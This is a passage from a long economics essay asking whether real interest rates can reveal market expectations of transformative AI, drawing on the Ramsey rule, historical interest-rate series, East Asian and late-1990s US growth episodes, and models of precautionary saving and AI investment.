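Central bankers already disagree about how to respond. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise r*, because firms will want more capital and households may save less. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, and former governor Stephen Miran expect AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time. If Warsh and Miran are right, faster growth could come with lower short-term real rates in the early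 years of a boom, although long-term rates would also depend on what investors expected to happen later.

Forecasting is still possible under the Lucas critique. Lucas thought that the critique rarely mattered for short-term forecasts, and that economists could predict responses to a change if they and the people affected understood it in the same way. They would do this by starting from people's goals and working out what those people would choose in the new circumstances. This favors the Ramsey rule over the regressions, because θ describes preferences, which are more likely to stay the same through a boom than the habits of central banks and pension funds on which the regressions depend.

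### Relationships that break

Economic relationships also change for reasons nobody identifies in advance. Lucas noticed that professional forecasters behaved as if this were true. They rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the constants when recent forecasts had been too high or too low. He compared this practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which every coefficient takes a small random step each period. In that model, forecasts for the next few months can be accurate, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts reach further ahead.

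Suppose the coefficient linking growth to real rates took a random step each year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten years, its total drift would have a standard deviation of about 0.3. A drift of that size would change the predicted effect on real rates by about 0.3 percentage points for one extra point of growth, and by about 9 for 28 extra points.

Later studies suggest that instability is common. In 1996, James Stock and Mark Watson tested 76 monthly series for the postwar US economy and found widespread instability in models of single series and in relationships between pairs. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail and concluded that the most damaging breaks were usually shifts in a variable's average level.

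A change in the slope of the fitted line could damage the AI argument more than a shift in its level. If real rates rose by 1 point for some unrelated reason, anyone using the four-country line would mistake the rise for about one point of faster growth. That error would be serious when judging whether investors expected growth of 3 or 4 percent, but minor when judging whether they were sure of 30 percent. A change in slope would be hard to notice at ordinary growth rates, yet it could make a prediction for 30 percent growth badly wrong.

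### The peso problem

Even a stable relationship can mislead if investors worry about an event that never happens in the sample. By the 1970s, Mexico had fixed the peso against the dollar for more than 20 years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones. Anyone who moved dollars into these deposits made a profit year after year. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46 percent.

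The higher interest had compensated savers for that risk. If savers saw a 10 percent chance each year of a 46 percent fall, they would have needed nearly 5 extra percentage points of interest to break even. A researcher whose data ended in 1975 would have seen the interest without the fall and might have concluded that savers were irrational.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) says a peso problem occurs when prices reflect the possibility of an outcome so different from today's conditions that markets look flawed even when they are not. *Peso Problems*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, shows that such possibilities can distort the measured relationship between asset prices and the fundamentals that should explain them.

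Tests often reject the expectations hypothesis, which holds that long-term interest rates reflect the short-term rates investors expect. One possible reason is that some interest-rate regimes appeared less often in the data than investors had reasonably expected. *"Peso Problem" Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 1997) allowed for this by modeling short-term rates in seven countries as switching between regimes, which considerably weakened the evidence against the hypothesis. The American data still looked somewhat implausible under the model until the paper also let the extra return on long-term bonds vary moderately over time.

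Past interest rates could also have reflected hopes and fears about unlikely events. If investors had once seen a 10 percent chance of a decade of explosive growth, the ten-year real rate would have been about 1 percentage point higher. If growth had then been ordinary, the data would show a high rate with no boom to explain it. Fear of a severe depression would have lowered rates, making them look too low for the growth that followed. Surveys do not fully solve this problem, because a forecaster who reports only the most likely outcome leaves out unlikely ones that still affect bond prices.

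The Mexican case also gives some support to the argument from interest rates. Savers demanded compensation for an event that had not occurred in two decades of data, so markets can price something outside the sample. But researchers can't use that sample to learn how large the response should be.

### Can theory carry the extrapolation?

Chow and colleagues have a good reply to most of these objections. They can extrapolate from theory, because the Ramsey rule is not limited to ordinary growth rates, and use the regressions only to check the mechanism. They also expect an AI growth explosion to "drown out" other influences. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin called the argument "a simple gut check" and said that it mainly rules out the most extreme growth scenarios in the near future.

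The nonlinear model in their January 2023 essay quantifies this reply. It assumes that growth is 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives, followed by an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and a 15 percent chance of extinction. With θ set to 1, the model calculates how much the 30-year real rate should rise under different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The baseline forecast comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

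| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8 percent, while the actual rate was 1.6 percent. This error of 1.2 points is as large as the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues describe the error as a known weakness of such simple models and focus on the differences between scenarios. But changes in the actual rate can also have other causes. It rose by 2 points during 2022, which they attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

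The effects of the two shortest timelines are large enough to stand out from movements like these, but those of a 10 or 20 percent chance by 2043 are not. The baseline's effect of three points is harder to judge, because it is larger than the rise in 2022 but smaller than the fall of over 4 points since 1970 in Rachel's model. These comparisons are not enough to establish Chow and colleagues' conclusion that markets are not expecting any timeline as short as the baseline.

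This reply still depends on θ. A decade of 30 percent annual growth would make people 14 times richer. An extra dollar would then be worth only 7 cents by today's standards if θ is 1, 19 cents if it is 0.63, and 59 cents if it is 0.2. In the last case, the boom would raise the real rate by less than 6 points even if investors were sure it was coming. A rise of that size would be visible, but only slightly larger than past movements with other causes.

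The reply that an AI boom would drown out other influences also assumes that those influences stay roughly as large as they have been. Chow and colleagues show that growth raises the real rate in several families of models, but many of these models contain other terms too. In one, the rate is lower when incomes are riskier for the households most eager to save. That risk can be nearly constant in ordinary times and still grow in an AI boom that threatens people's jobs.

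In at least one model of transformative AI, faster growth does not come with higher interest rates. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labor raises growth from 2 percent to 11 percent, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. This theoretical result shows that a very large shock can lower interest rates in a model where people still prefer steady consumption. It depends on the model's assumptions, so it does not show that rates would fall in practice.

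If investors became confident that explosive growth was close and that they would share in it, real rates would very probably rise above their historical range. But we can't determine from the data and theory whether a real rate of 3 percent reflects a 5 percent chance of such growth or none.

Better evidence would have to come from larger changes in growth. In the prediction formula, observations far from the average reduce the error in the slope much more than observations near it. If the five-year changes in growth forecasts were typically half a point, a single reliable case in which expected growth rose by 8 points would add more information about the slope than all 183 observations together, assuming the relationship is linear. Chow and colleagues suggest studying the Industrial Revolution, China and the fast-growing East Asian economies, but say the main obstacle is measuring the real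 interest rates of the time.

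## Did interest rates rise when growth jumped in the past?

The nearest precedents for a jump in growth are the industrial revolution, the postwar booms in Japan, South Korea and China, and, on a smaller scale, the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. Long-term real rates fell during the industrial revolution. The rates savers could earn in East Asia mostly stayed low during the booms there. Real yields in the United States rose for about three years before falling.

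### Seven centuries of falling rates

Governments have sold long-term debt since the Middle Ages. Schmelzing (2020), in *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the ‘suprasecular’ decline*, used archives and printed records to reconstruct real interest rates for every year back to the early fourteenth century. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, tested an updated version of this series, which covers eight countries. They left out forced loans, such as those a king could order a city to make at 0 percent, because these did not carry market rates. They estimated expected inflation as a weighted average of the previous seven years' inflation. The errors in these backward-looking estimates should largely cancel over a century.

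Real interest rates fell by about 1.6 percentage points a century, according to *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Growth rose over the same centuries. The table gives the period averages that Rogoff and colleagues report, in percent a year. Growth per head is output growth minus population growth, and it is closer to the growth rate used in the Ramsey rule.

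| Period | Output growth | Population growth | Growth per head | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.31 | 11.17 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.87 |
| 1800–1914 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 3.67 |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.18 | 1.14 |

Growth per person was about 0.9 percentage points higher in 1800–1914 than in the three centuries before. With θ at 1, the basic model predicts that real interest rates would have risen by the same amount, but they fell by 2.2 points. In the last period, growth rose by another 1.1 points and real rates fell by another 2.5 points.

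After filtering out all movements shorter than a century, Rogoff and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between real rates and output growth. They call it statistically significant, but the 90 percent interval, −0.85 to 0.10, includes zero. Seven centuries of data can include only about seven fluctuations of that length. They also point out that growth and real rates have moved together only since the second half of the twentieth century, the period that nearly all the modern evidence for a positive link comes from.

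The series is strong evidence that something other than growth pushed real rates down for hundreds of years. It is weaker evidence about the effect of growth, because a steady decline from another cause could hide it. One rough check is to compare each period with a straight line falling by 1.6 points a century. Real rates averaged about 0.6 points below that line in 1500–1800 and about 0.5 points above it in 1800–1914, a difference of about 1.1 points, which is close to the rise the model predicts. But rates were also 0.8 points above the line before 1500, when there was hardly any growth, and they dropped back below it after 1914, when growth was fastest. The true trend may simply be curved. In the formal tests, the only breaks that appear consistently are around the Black Death and in 1557, when several of Europe's largest governments defaulted at once, and neither is related to industrial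 growth.

Rogoff and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the decline. Their possible explanations are falling default risk, bonds that became easier to sell, and a theory that patient families had more children, which gradually made the population more patient. Longer lives can't explain most of the decline, because life expectancy shows no clear trend before the nineteenth century.

All of these causes work slowly. A trend of 1.6 basis points a year lowers real rates by about half a percentage point over 30 years, which would offset very little of the effect that Chow and colleagues expect from transformative AI. The trend matters much more for estimating θ from the distant past.

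### English land during the industrial revolution

Governments became safer borrowers over these centuries, so the return on land is a useful check because land can't default. Gregory Clark's *The Cost of Capital and Medieval Agricultural Technique* found that the return on capital in England before 1350 was at least two and a half times its level after 1750. Clark's draft book chapter *Institutions* found that the real price of English farmland barely changed from decade to decade between 1200 and 1349. This suggests that ownership was secure, so the high medieval return does not seem to be compensation for the risk of losing one's land. Most of the fall in returns therefore happened before industrial growth began, and default risk cannot be the only reason for it.

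In *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out*, Clark collected records of English charities that bought, sold and rented out property between 1725 and 1839. A year's rent on farmland averaged 4.2 percent of its price before 1760, 3.5 percent from 1760 to 1799, and 3.3 percent from 1800 to 1839. Housing yielded roughly 5 percent, before repairs, for most of the period after 1780. Neither yield rose as industrial growth began.

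These yields understate the real return on land if buyers expected rents to grow, because such buyers would accept a lower rent at first. The full return is the yield plus the expected growth of real rents. Clark treats that growth as close to zero in the long run, but between 1760 and 1814 real farm rents rose by about 28 percent, or 0.45 percent a year. If buyers expected this, their full return after 1760 was about 4 percent, almost the same as before. Expected rent growth would then explain most of the fall in the yield, but the full return still did not rise.

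Temin and Voth (2005) report in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution* that output per head probably never grew faster than 1.5 percent a year between 1750 and 1850, so growth rose by about one percentage point from its earlier rate. With a growth coefficient between 0.5 and 1, real interest rates would have risen by 0.5 to 1 points over several decades. Clark's estimates for each five-year period are uncertain by about plus or minus 0.4 points. Averages over 40 years are more precise, so a rise of a full point would probably have been visible, but a rise of half a point could easily have been lost among other changes.

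People at the time would also have had to expect the growth, but a saver in 1780 had no growth statistics and no earlier industrial revolution to learn from. Britain held its first census in 1801. Clark mentions a 420-page history of the national debt, published in 1810 to alarm readers about the debt's size, that never compared the debt with national income.

The largest disturbance was Britain's repeated wars with France, which it funded mainly by borrowing. Borrowing reached 15 percent of GDP in 1796, and the market value of the debt rose from 0.8 times GDP in 1727 to more than twice GDP in 1824. Both this borrowing and faster growth should have pushed real rates up, yet land yields did not rise. Clark calls this a puzzle and tentatively suggests that the falling share of income from land and houses offset the upward pressure on rates. That share fell from about 27 percent of GDP in the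 early eighteenth century to about 18 percent in the 1830s, so people who would once have lived on rents may have bought government bonds instead.

From 1714, usury laws banned interest above 5 percent on mortgages and private loans, so when credit was scarce, lenders turned borrowers away instead of charging more. In the early eighteenth century Hoare's, a London bank whose ledgers Temin and Voth studied, made 92 percent of its interest-bearing loans at exactly the legal maximum. They conclude that interest rates from this period are a poor guide to how scarce credit was, and that government borrowing did crowd out private loans. This is a good reason to ignore the rates on private loans, but it does less damage to the evidence from land, which the usury laws did not cover. If capital had become very scarce, savers who could not lend at 8 percent could have bought land instead, but they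 would have paid only prices low enough to give a similar return.

Government bond yields are an imperfect guide to how interest rates responded to growth, because they also rise when investors fear default. During the wars of 1794 to 1815, British perpetual bonds, called consols, yielded on average 0.67 percentage points more after tax than people earned by paying off fixed charges they owed to the Crown, which carried no default risk. The gap had disappeared by the 1820s. Clark infers that investors doubted the government would pay in full during the wars, and that consol yields later fell partly because confidence returned.

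Real rates also fell in places that had no industrial revolution of their own. *Was Capital Expensive in the Colonial Countryside?* (Nagar 2026) estimates the return on land in part of northern India in four ways, and all four estimates fell a lot during the nineteenth century. By 1900, the ratio of rents to land prices there was about the same as in England.

The industrial revolution therefore isn't evidence that growth booms raise interest rates, as the basic model predicts, but it is also a poor test of that model. The predicted effect was small, other forces affected interest rates as much or more, and people had little chance of forecasting the growth. None of these problems would apply to a jump to 30 percent growth that investors saw coming.

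### Fast growth and cheap money in East Asia

Japan grew by 9 or 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, South Korea by about 8 percent from the 1960s to the 1990s, and China by about 10 percent for three decades after 1980. The predicted effect of such fast growth on interest rates is substantial. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 7 to 10 percent implies a real rate of 8 to 11 percent. Even with a coefficient of 0.5 on growth, the rate would be 4.5 to 6 percent.

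Savers earned far less than this. In Japan during the 1960s, a one-year deposit paid about 5.5 percent, but consumer prices rose about as fast, so the real return was around zero. Chinese deposits also paid about zero after inflation in the 2000s, and less than zero in years such as 2008. *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates* (Obstfeld 2023) charts China's long-term real rate, which stayed between −2 and 4 percent from 2002 to 2023, even though the economy grew by more than 14 percent in 2007. The rate fell before the 2008 financial crisis and rose again later, when growth was slowing.

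The main reason is that governments set these rates. Japan capped deposit rates by law from 1947, and China kept a ceiling until 2015. Both restricted the movement of money abroad, so households could not easily earn more elsewhere. Banks lent the cheap deposits to favored companies. South Korea raised its deposit rates sharply in 1965, and savers earned high real returns for a few years, but in the 1970s inflation often exceeded what banks paid. Korean businesses that could not get a bank loan borrowed from informal lenders, who often charged 40 percent a year or more, well above inflation. Part of that compensated lenders for defaults. Still, the informal rates suggest that capital was scarce and that the official rates did not reflect this, as in eighteenth-century London.

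A ceiling on interest rates explains why rates were low, but not why people saved so much at those rates. In the basic model, people who expect to be much richer save less, but in East Asia they saved more. Japan's national saving rose from about a quarter of GDP in the mid-1950s to nearly 40 percent around 1970, and South Korea's rose from under 10 percent in the early 1960s to well over 30 percent in the late 1980s. China's saving rate was already 32.6 percent in 1980, and Obstfeld reports a rise to 42.3 percent in 2003 and 51.6 percent in 2008.

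Christopher Carroll, Jody Overland and David Weil offered an explanation in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation* (2000). In their model, people judge their standard of living partly against what they are used to. A family whose income doubles is already comfortable by its old standards, and it knows that if it gets used to luxuries, it will need them to feel comfortable later. So it raises its spending gradually and saves much of the new income in the meantime. Faster growth can therefore increase saving, even though people expect to be richer.

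Habits of this kind also change the Ramsey rule. Let h measure how much habit matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (people care only about how their spending compares with their habit). Once spending and habits are growing at the same pace, the rule becomes

r = ρ + [θ − h(θ − 1)]g

If θ is 3 and h is 0.75, the coefficient on growth is 1.5 instead of 3, so growth of 10 percent gives a real rate of 16 percent instead of 31. But for any θ above 1, the coefficient stays between 1 and θ, however strong the habit. Habits can therefore help explain why East Asian families saved so much, but they do not make the predicted market interest rate low.

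Zheng Song, Kjetil Storesletten and Fabrizio Zilibotti explain China's case differently in *Growing Like China* (2011). In their model, private firms are more productive than state-owned firms but can't get bank loans, so their owners save heavily to pay for expansion. State firms can borrow, but they shrink as private firms outcompete them. Workers' deposits keep growing while lending to state firms falls, and the banks invest the surplus abroad. Private firms earn high returns on their capital throughout, but depositors don't receive those returns, so the interest rate on safe assets shows no sign of the boom.

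Obstfeld mentions other influences specific to China, such as the state's preference for investment over consumption and the lack of a social safety net, which gives families a reason to save for illness and old age.

### One country or the whole world

Any single country is also a flawed test, because countries can borrow from each other. Obstfeld uses a model by the economist Lloyd Metzler in which two countries can lend to each other freely. Each would have its own real interest rate if it were closed off. When they can lend to each other, they share one rate, and the country that would have had the higher rate borrows from the other. If people in a small economy expect rapid growth, they can borrow abroad at the world rate to spend some of their future income now. This borrowing leads to a trade deficit but barely affects interest rates.

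If growth accelerates everywhere, countries can't all borrow from abroad, so the real interest rate has to rise. Chow and colleagues have this case in mind, and low rates in one fast-growing country, which can borrow from abroad, are not evidence against it. If AI made a few countries rich long before the others, the slower countries could lend to the faster ones, so rates would rise less than if growth accelerated everywhere.

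The direction of lending is harder to reconcile with the basic model. China should have borrowed from abroad against its future income, but it became a large lender, and one big enough to affect the world interest rate. By 2023 it accounted for 7.5 percentage points of a world saving rate of 26.3 percent, and Obstfeld judges that its high saving relative to investment helps keep real rates down worldwide. After 2000, growth picked up across poorer countries generally, and their combined saving rate rose to about 33 percent of GDP by 2007. Real rates in rich countries continued to fall over this period, and the extra saving probably contributed.

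I think East Asia's low interest rates are mostly a reason to doubt the comparison with an AI boom, because officials set many of the rates and the rest depended on world markets. The rise in saving is evidence against at least the simplest form of the model, which predicts that saving would fall. But households in rich countries may not respond to an AI boom by saving more. They have better access to credit than Chinese families had in 2000, and the companies at the center of the AI boom borrow heavily, unlike the private firms in *Growing Like China*.

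### The American boom of the late 1990s

In the late 1990s the United States had open capital markets, no ceilings on deposit rates and, from 1997, inflation-linked bonds. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3 percent in the second half of the 1990s, as companies bought computers and built networks. If long-term real rates rise by 0.5 to 1 point for each extra point of expected growth, they would have risen by about 0.7 to 1.4 points if investors had expected all of that increase to last. But professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by only about half a point, which implies a rise in rates of 0.25 to 0.5 points.

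The Treasury sold its first ten-year inflation-linked bond in January 1997 at a real yield of about 3.4 percent. By January 2000 the yield was about 4.3 percent. This is the best precedent for the basic model because the rise of 0.9 percentage points is in the predicted direction and plausible in size. The United States also behaved like the borrowing country in Metzler's model. Its trade deficit widened as foreign money came in, which would have made rates rise less than in a closed economy.

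Part of the rise had other causes. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent between June 1999 and May 2000, and the new bonds were hard to trade in their first years, so buyers wanted a higher yield. The government was also running surpluses and paying off debt, which put downward pressure on yields. Three years of data from one country are not enough to separate these influences.

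The next few years fit the model less well. Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, but the ten-year real yield had fallen to about 2 percent by 2003. The stock market had crashed, the Federal Reserve had cut its policy rate to 1 percent, and companies that had overspent on equipment had stopped investing. Expected growth may have mattered less for real rates than the demand for money to invest, which rose and collapsed with the boom. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, also emphasizes investment demand. He writes that if the 1990s have a lesson, it is that real rates may need to rise, possibly by more than any fall in expected inflation, when new technology raises the expected return on investment. He adds that central banks could otherwise turn a boom into a bubble.

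The American rise was also an exception at the time. In the twelve rich countries that Obstfeld studied, average long-term real rates fell strongly after the mid-1990s. He doubts that any single cause explains the whole decline. The best-known explanation, high saving in Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98, seems incomplete because real rates had started to fall by the early 1990s and kept falling long after the crisis. He thinks different causes dominated at different times, so he calls it "especially perilous" to forecast future real rates from past ones.

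His warning is weaker against Chow and colleagues' claim that an AI growth explosion would outweigh other influences, but it applies directly to forecasts of interest rates in ordinary times. The ten-year American real yield fell from 4.3 percent in January 2000 to below zero in 2012, which no forecast based on the productivity boom would have predicted.

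## Can uncertainty cancel the effect of faster growth on interest rates?

The Ramsey rule assumes that future growth is known, but AI's effect on incomes is uncertain. People usually save more when their future is uncertain, in case things go badly, which economists call precautionary saving. This lowers real interest rates, counteracting the rise caused by consumption smoothing. The effect is small in ordinary times, but with transformative AI it could be large enough to hold rates down even if people expected to be several times richer on average.

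### Why average growth is not enough

Marginal utility is the benefit a person gets from one extra dollar of consumption. In the basic model, someone who consumes C times as much as today has a marginal utility of C^(−θ), compared with 1 today. If θ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts their marginal utility to a quarter, and halving their consumption quadruples it.

Suppose consumption will either rise by half or fall by half next year, with equal chances. Average consumption doesn't change, but marginal utility will be either 0.44 or 4 times today's level, for an average of 2.2. A safe dollar next year is worth more than twice as much as a dollar today, because it might arrive when people badly need it. People would therefore buy a safe bond even at a heavily negative interest rate.

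The yield on a safe bond that pays out in T years therefore depends on expected marginal utility:

r = ρ − (1/T) × ln E[(C_T / C_0)^(−θ)]

Here C_T / C_0 is future consumption divided by today's, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve, the formula simplifies to one that Chow and colleagues give:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, where g is now the average growth rate in logarithms. The last term is the effect of precautionary saving, where Var is the variance of growth. A one-point surprise in growth changes marginal utility by about θ percent, so the variance of marginal utility is θ² times the variance of growth. The ½ comes from averaging marginal utility over a bell curve of growth surprises, where bad surprises raise it by more than equally large good ones lower it.

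Suppose θ is 2 and average growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, which adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate through the growth term. If each year's growth surprise were independent of the others, annual growth would need a standard deviation of about 28 points to cancel that increase. But much of the uncertainty about AI concerns whether a boom will happen at all, which would move growth in the same direction in every year of the decade. A standard deviation of 9 points in the decade's average growth would then be enough.

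Precautionary saving may already be stronger than this formula suggests. According to *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026), a standard model with consumption growth of about 2.3 percent gives a real rate of about 3.2 percent, but short-term real rates have averaged 1 to 2 percent since the Second World War. Economists call this gap the risk-free rate puzzle. The paper explains it with a model in which people differ in patience, which strengthens precautionary saving. The puzzle has other explanations, but it is a reason not to dismiss precautionary saving just because the formula's last term is tiny in ordinary times.

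### A small chance of a large loss

In an example with a ten-year bond, ρ is 1 percent and θ is 2. Everyone's consumption has an 80 percent chance of quadrupling over the decade and a 20 percent chance of halving. Expected consumption is therefore 3.3 times today's level, equivalent to growth of nearly 13 percent a year.

If consumption were certain to reach 3.3 times today's level, the bond would yield about 25 percent a year. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, it would yield 5 percent. With the gamble, it yields only about 2.6 percent, so the prospect of a boom has lowered the interest rate below its level under ordinary growth.

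Marginal utility is 1/16 if consumption quadruples and 4 if it halves, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 4, or 0.85. The halving accounts for 0.80 of that and the boom for only 0.05, so a bigger boom would hardly raise the yield. Even if the boom brought unlimited wealth, the yield would be only 3.2 percent.

The chance of loss matters far more. If consumption were certain to quadruple, the yield would be 29 percent. A 5 percent chance that consumption halves instead cuts the yield to 14 percent, and a 10 percent chance cuts it to 9 percent. With about a 15 percent chance, the yield returns to 5 percent, its level under ordinary growth. The size of the loss matters too. If consumption fell by a quarter rather than a half in the bad outcome, the yield in the original example would be 10 percent.

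The answer also changes with θ:

| θ | Ordinary 2% growth | 3.3 times for certain | 80% chance of 4 times, 20% chance of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 24.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 36.8% | −3.8% |

When growth is certain, a higher θ always raises the rate, but with the gamble it raises the rate at first and then lowers it, because a higher θ also makes the loss more painful. The gamble raises the rate above its ordinary level when θ is below about 1.7 and lowers it below that level when θ is higher. So economists who use a high θ to argue that a boom would raise rates sharply must also accept that a modest chance of loss could prevent the rise.

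In this example, people survive the loss but are poorer, so they value the bond's payment highly. The prospect of extinction would instead raise the yield.

The bell-curve formula would miss much of this because it doesn't capture how lopsided the risk is. With the same average and variance of log growth, it gives a yield of 6.6 percent instead of 2.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi also assumed a bell curve, for the logarithm of consumption, when they used a simple model to study why US bond yields tended to fall around the releases of major AI models. They found that changes in uncertainty explained very little of the fall. Because of that assumption, their result is evidence against a general increase in uncertainty, but weaker evidence against a growing fear of a rare, severe loss.

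### What AI companies' spending implies

Those probabilities were made up. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to infer realistic ones from how much technology companies spend. Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most investment in AI infrastructure. Their combined capital spending was:

| Year | Spending, $ billions |
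|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

The 2026 figure is about 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The 2027 figure is less certain because none of the companies has published a forecast for that year.

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until another dollar of equipment just earns its cost. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to its productivity. Equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so 2022 spending of $155 billion would just maintain a stock of $620 billion. Spending of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027 is enough to expand that stock to about 2.7 times its old size in one year and keep it there for three more. They conclude that managers must believe productivity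 in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its old level.

Managers could be wrong. The spending could be a bubble, or each company could be building for a market that only one will win. But other considerations point to a larger boom. The spending is concentrated in the later years, so equipment has less time to wear out. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimate that allowing for this would raise the figure to between 3.4 and 5.0.

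The boom applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before it. What happens next depends on whether more booms follow. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter said that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. The two flips give these scenarios:

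| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the singularity scenario adds about 8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, far below the threshold for explosive growth. These figures exclude any benefit of cheap AI to other industries, so they could be too low. Readers can change the main inputs in Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*.

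Wachter and Wachter put the chance of another boom after 2030 at about 4 percent a year, which they infer from share prices. Companies in the S&P 500 pay dividends worth about 1 percent of their share price. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance that dividends multiply by 2.7 gives average growth of 6.8 percent, close to the required 7 percent.

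This step is less reliable than the first. The required return of 8 percent includes an assumed equity premium of 5 percentage points, and a premium of 4 points would imply growth of 6 percent instead of 7. The step also treats dividend growth for the whole stock market as growth in the AI sector. The whole economy would approach 7 percent growth only once AI made up nearly all of it.

More importantly, growth could average 7 percent without being steady. In 44 percent of the model's simulated futures, no further boom arrives between 2030 and 2050. Most of the expected growth comes from a few futures with several booms.

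### Half a point on the safe rate, three on shares

Wachter and Wachter then ask how this would affect interest rates. They use preferences that separate risk aversion from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, both of which the basic model captures in θ. They fix the elasticity at 1 and vary risk aversion from 1 to 6.

Their main result assumes a risk aversion of 3 and a long run in which AI has become the whole economy. The risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point, from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, and the equity premium by about 3 points. They also consider a case in which AI stays at its 2030 share of output. The table shows the increases, in percentage points, compared with an economy without AI booms. The first column of increases uses AI's share in the singularity scenario.

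| Risk aversion | Safe rate, AI at 39% of output | Safe rate, AI the whole economy | Equity premium, AI the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

When AI is the whole economy, the increases in the safe rate and the equity premium add up to about 3.7 points in every row. The booms add the same amount to expected consumption growth in this calculation, which counts only a boom's immediate effect, before companies install new equipment. With an elasticity of 1, higher expected growth raises the total return on wealth point for point, as in the standard example. Risk aversion determines how much of that increase is in the safe rate and how much is in the equity premium. If the same growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by the full 3.7 points.

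Precaution matters in this model even though an AI boom never makes anyone poorer. This is because people with risk aversion above 1 and an elasticity of 1 value an extra dollar more in a year that turns out worse than they had reason to hope. Once a boom is possible, a year without one is such a year, and a safe bond pays out then too.

The elasticity matters at least as much as risk aversion, but Wachter and Wachter don't vary it. We can extend their model to other values. With risk aversion at 3 and AI as the whole economy, the result is approximately

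rise in safe rate = 1.5 × (1 / elasticity) − 1.0

The 1.5 is the steady extra growth, in points a year, that people would find as attractive as the chance of a boom. The 1.0 is the effect of precaution. The safe rate rises by 2 points if the elasticity is 0.5 and falls by about 0.2 points if it is 2. Both elasticities are within the range that Chow and colleagues describe as usual. The average coefficient in their regressions is about 0.5. If read as one divided by the elasticity, it implies an elasticity of about 2, which would leave the safe rate almost unchanged or slightly lower.

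So the half-point figure is not a reliable forecast. But if the same average growth had been certain, the rate would have risen by about 7 points with an elasticity of 0.5 and by nearly 2 points with an elasticity of 2. Uncertainty removes most or all of the increase at each elasticity.

Timing also matters, because the published rates apply after 2030, when booms are rare. If we put a 50 percent chance of a boom into the same formula, with AI at 8 percent of the economy and risk aversion at 3, the one-year safe rate rises by about 2.5 points, because a likely gain of modest size gives people little reason to save as a precaution. Two such years would add about half a point to a ten-year yield.

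Government bond yields might rise less than the safe rate. Faster growth makes public debt easier to repay, so investors would demand less compensation for the risk of default. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in the United States.

### When a boom is bad news for investors

Wachter and Wachter's model has a single representative household, so everyone shares in an AI boom. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) instead assumes that a boom makes the typical investor poorer. Chen wrote the outline and the tests for the paper, and AI agents generated nearly all of the rest.

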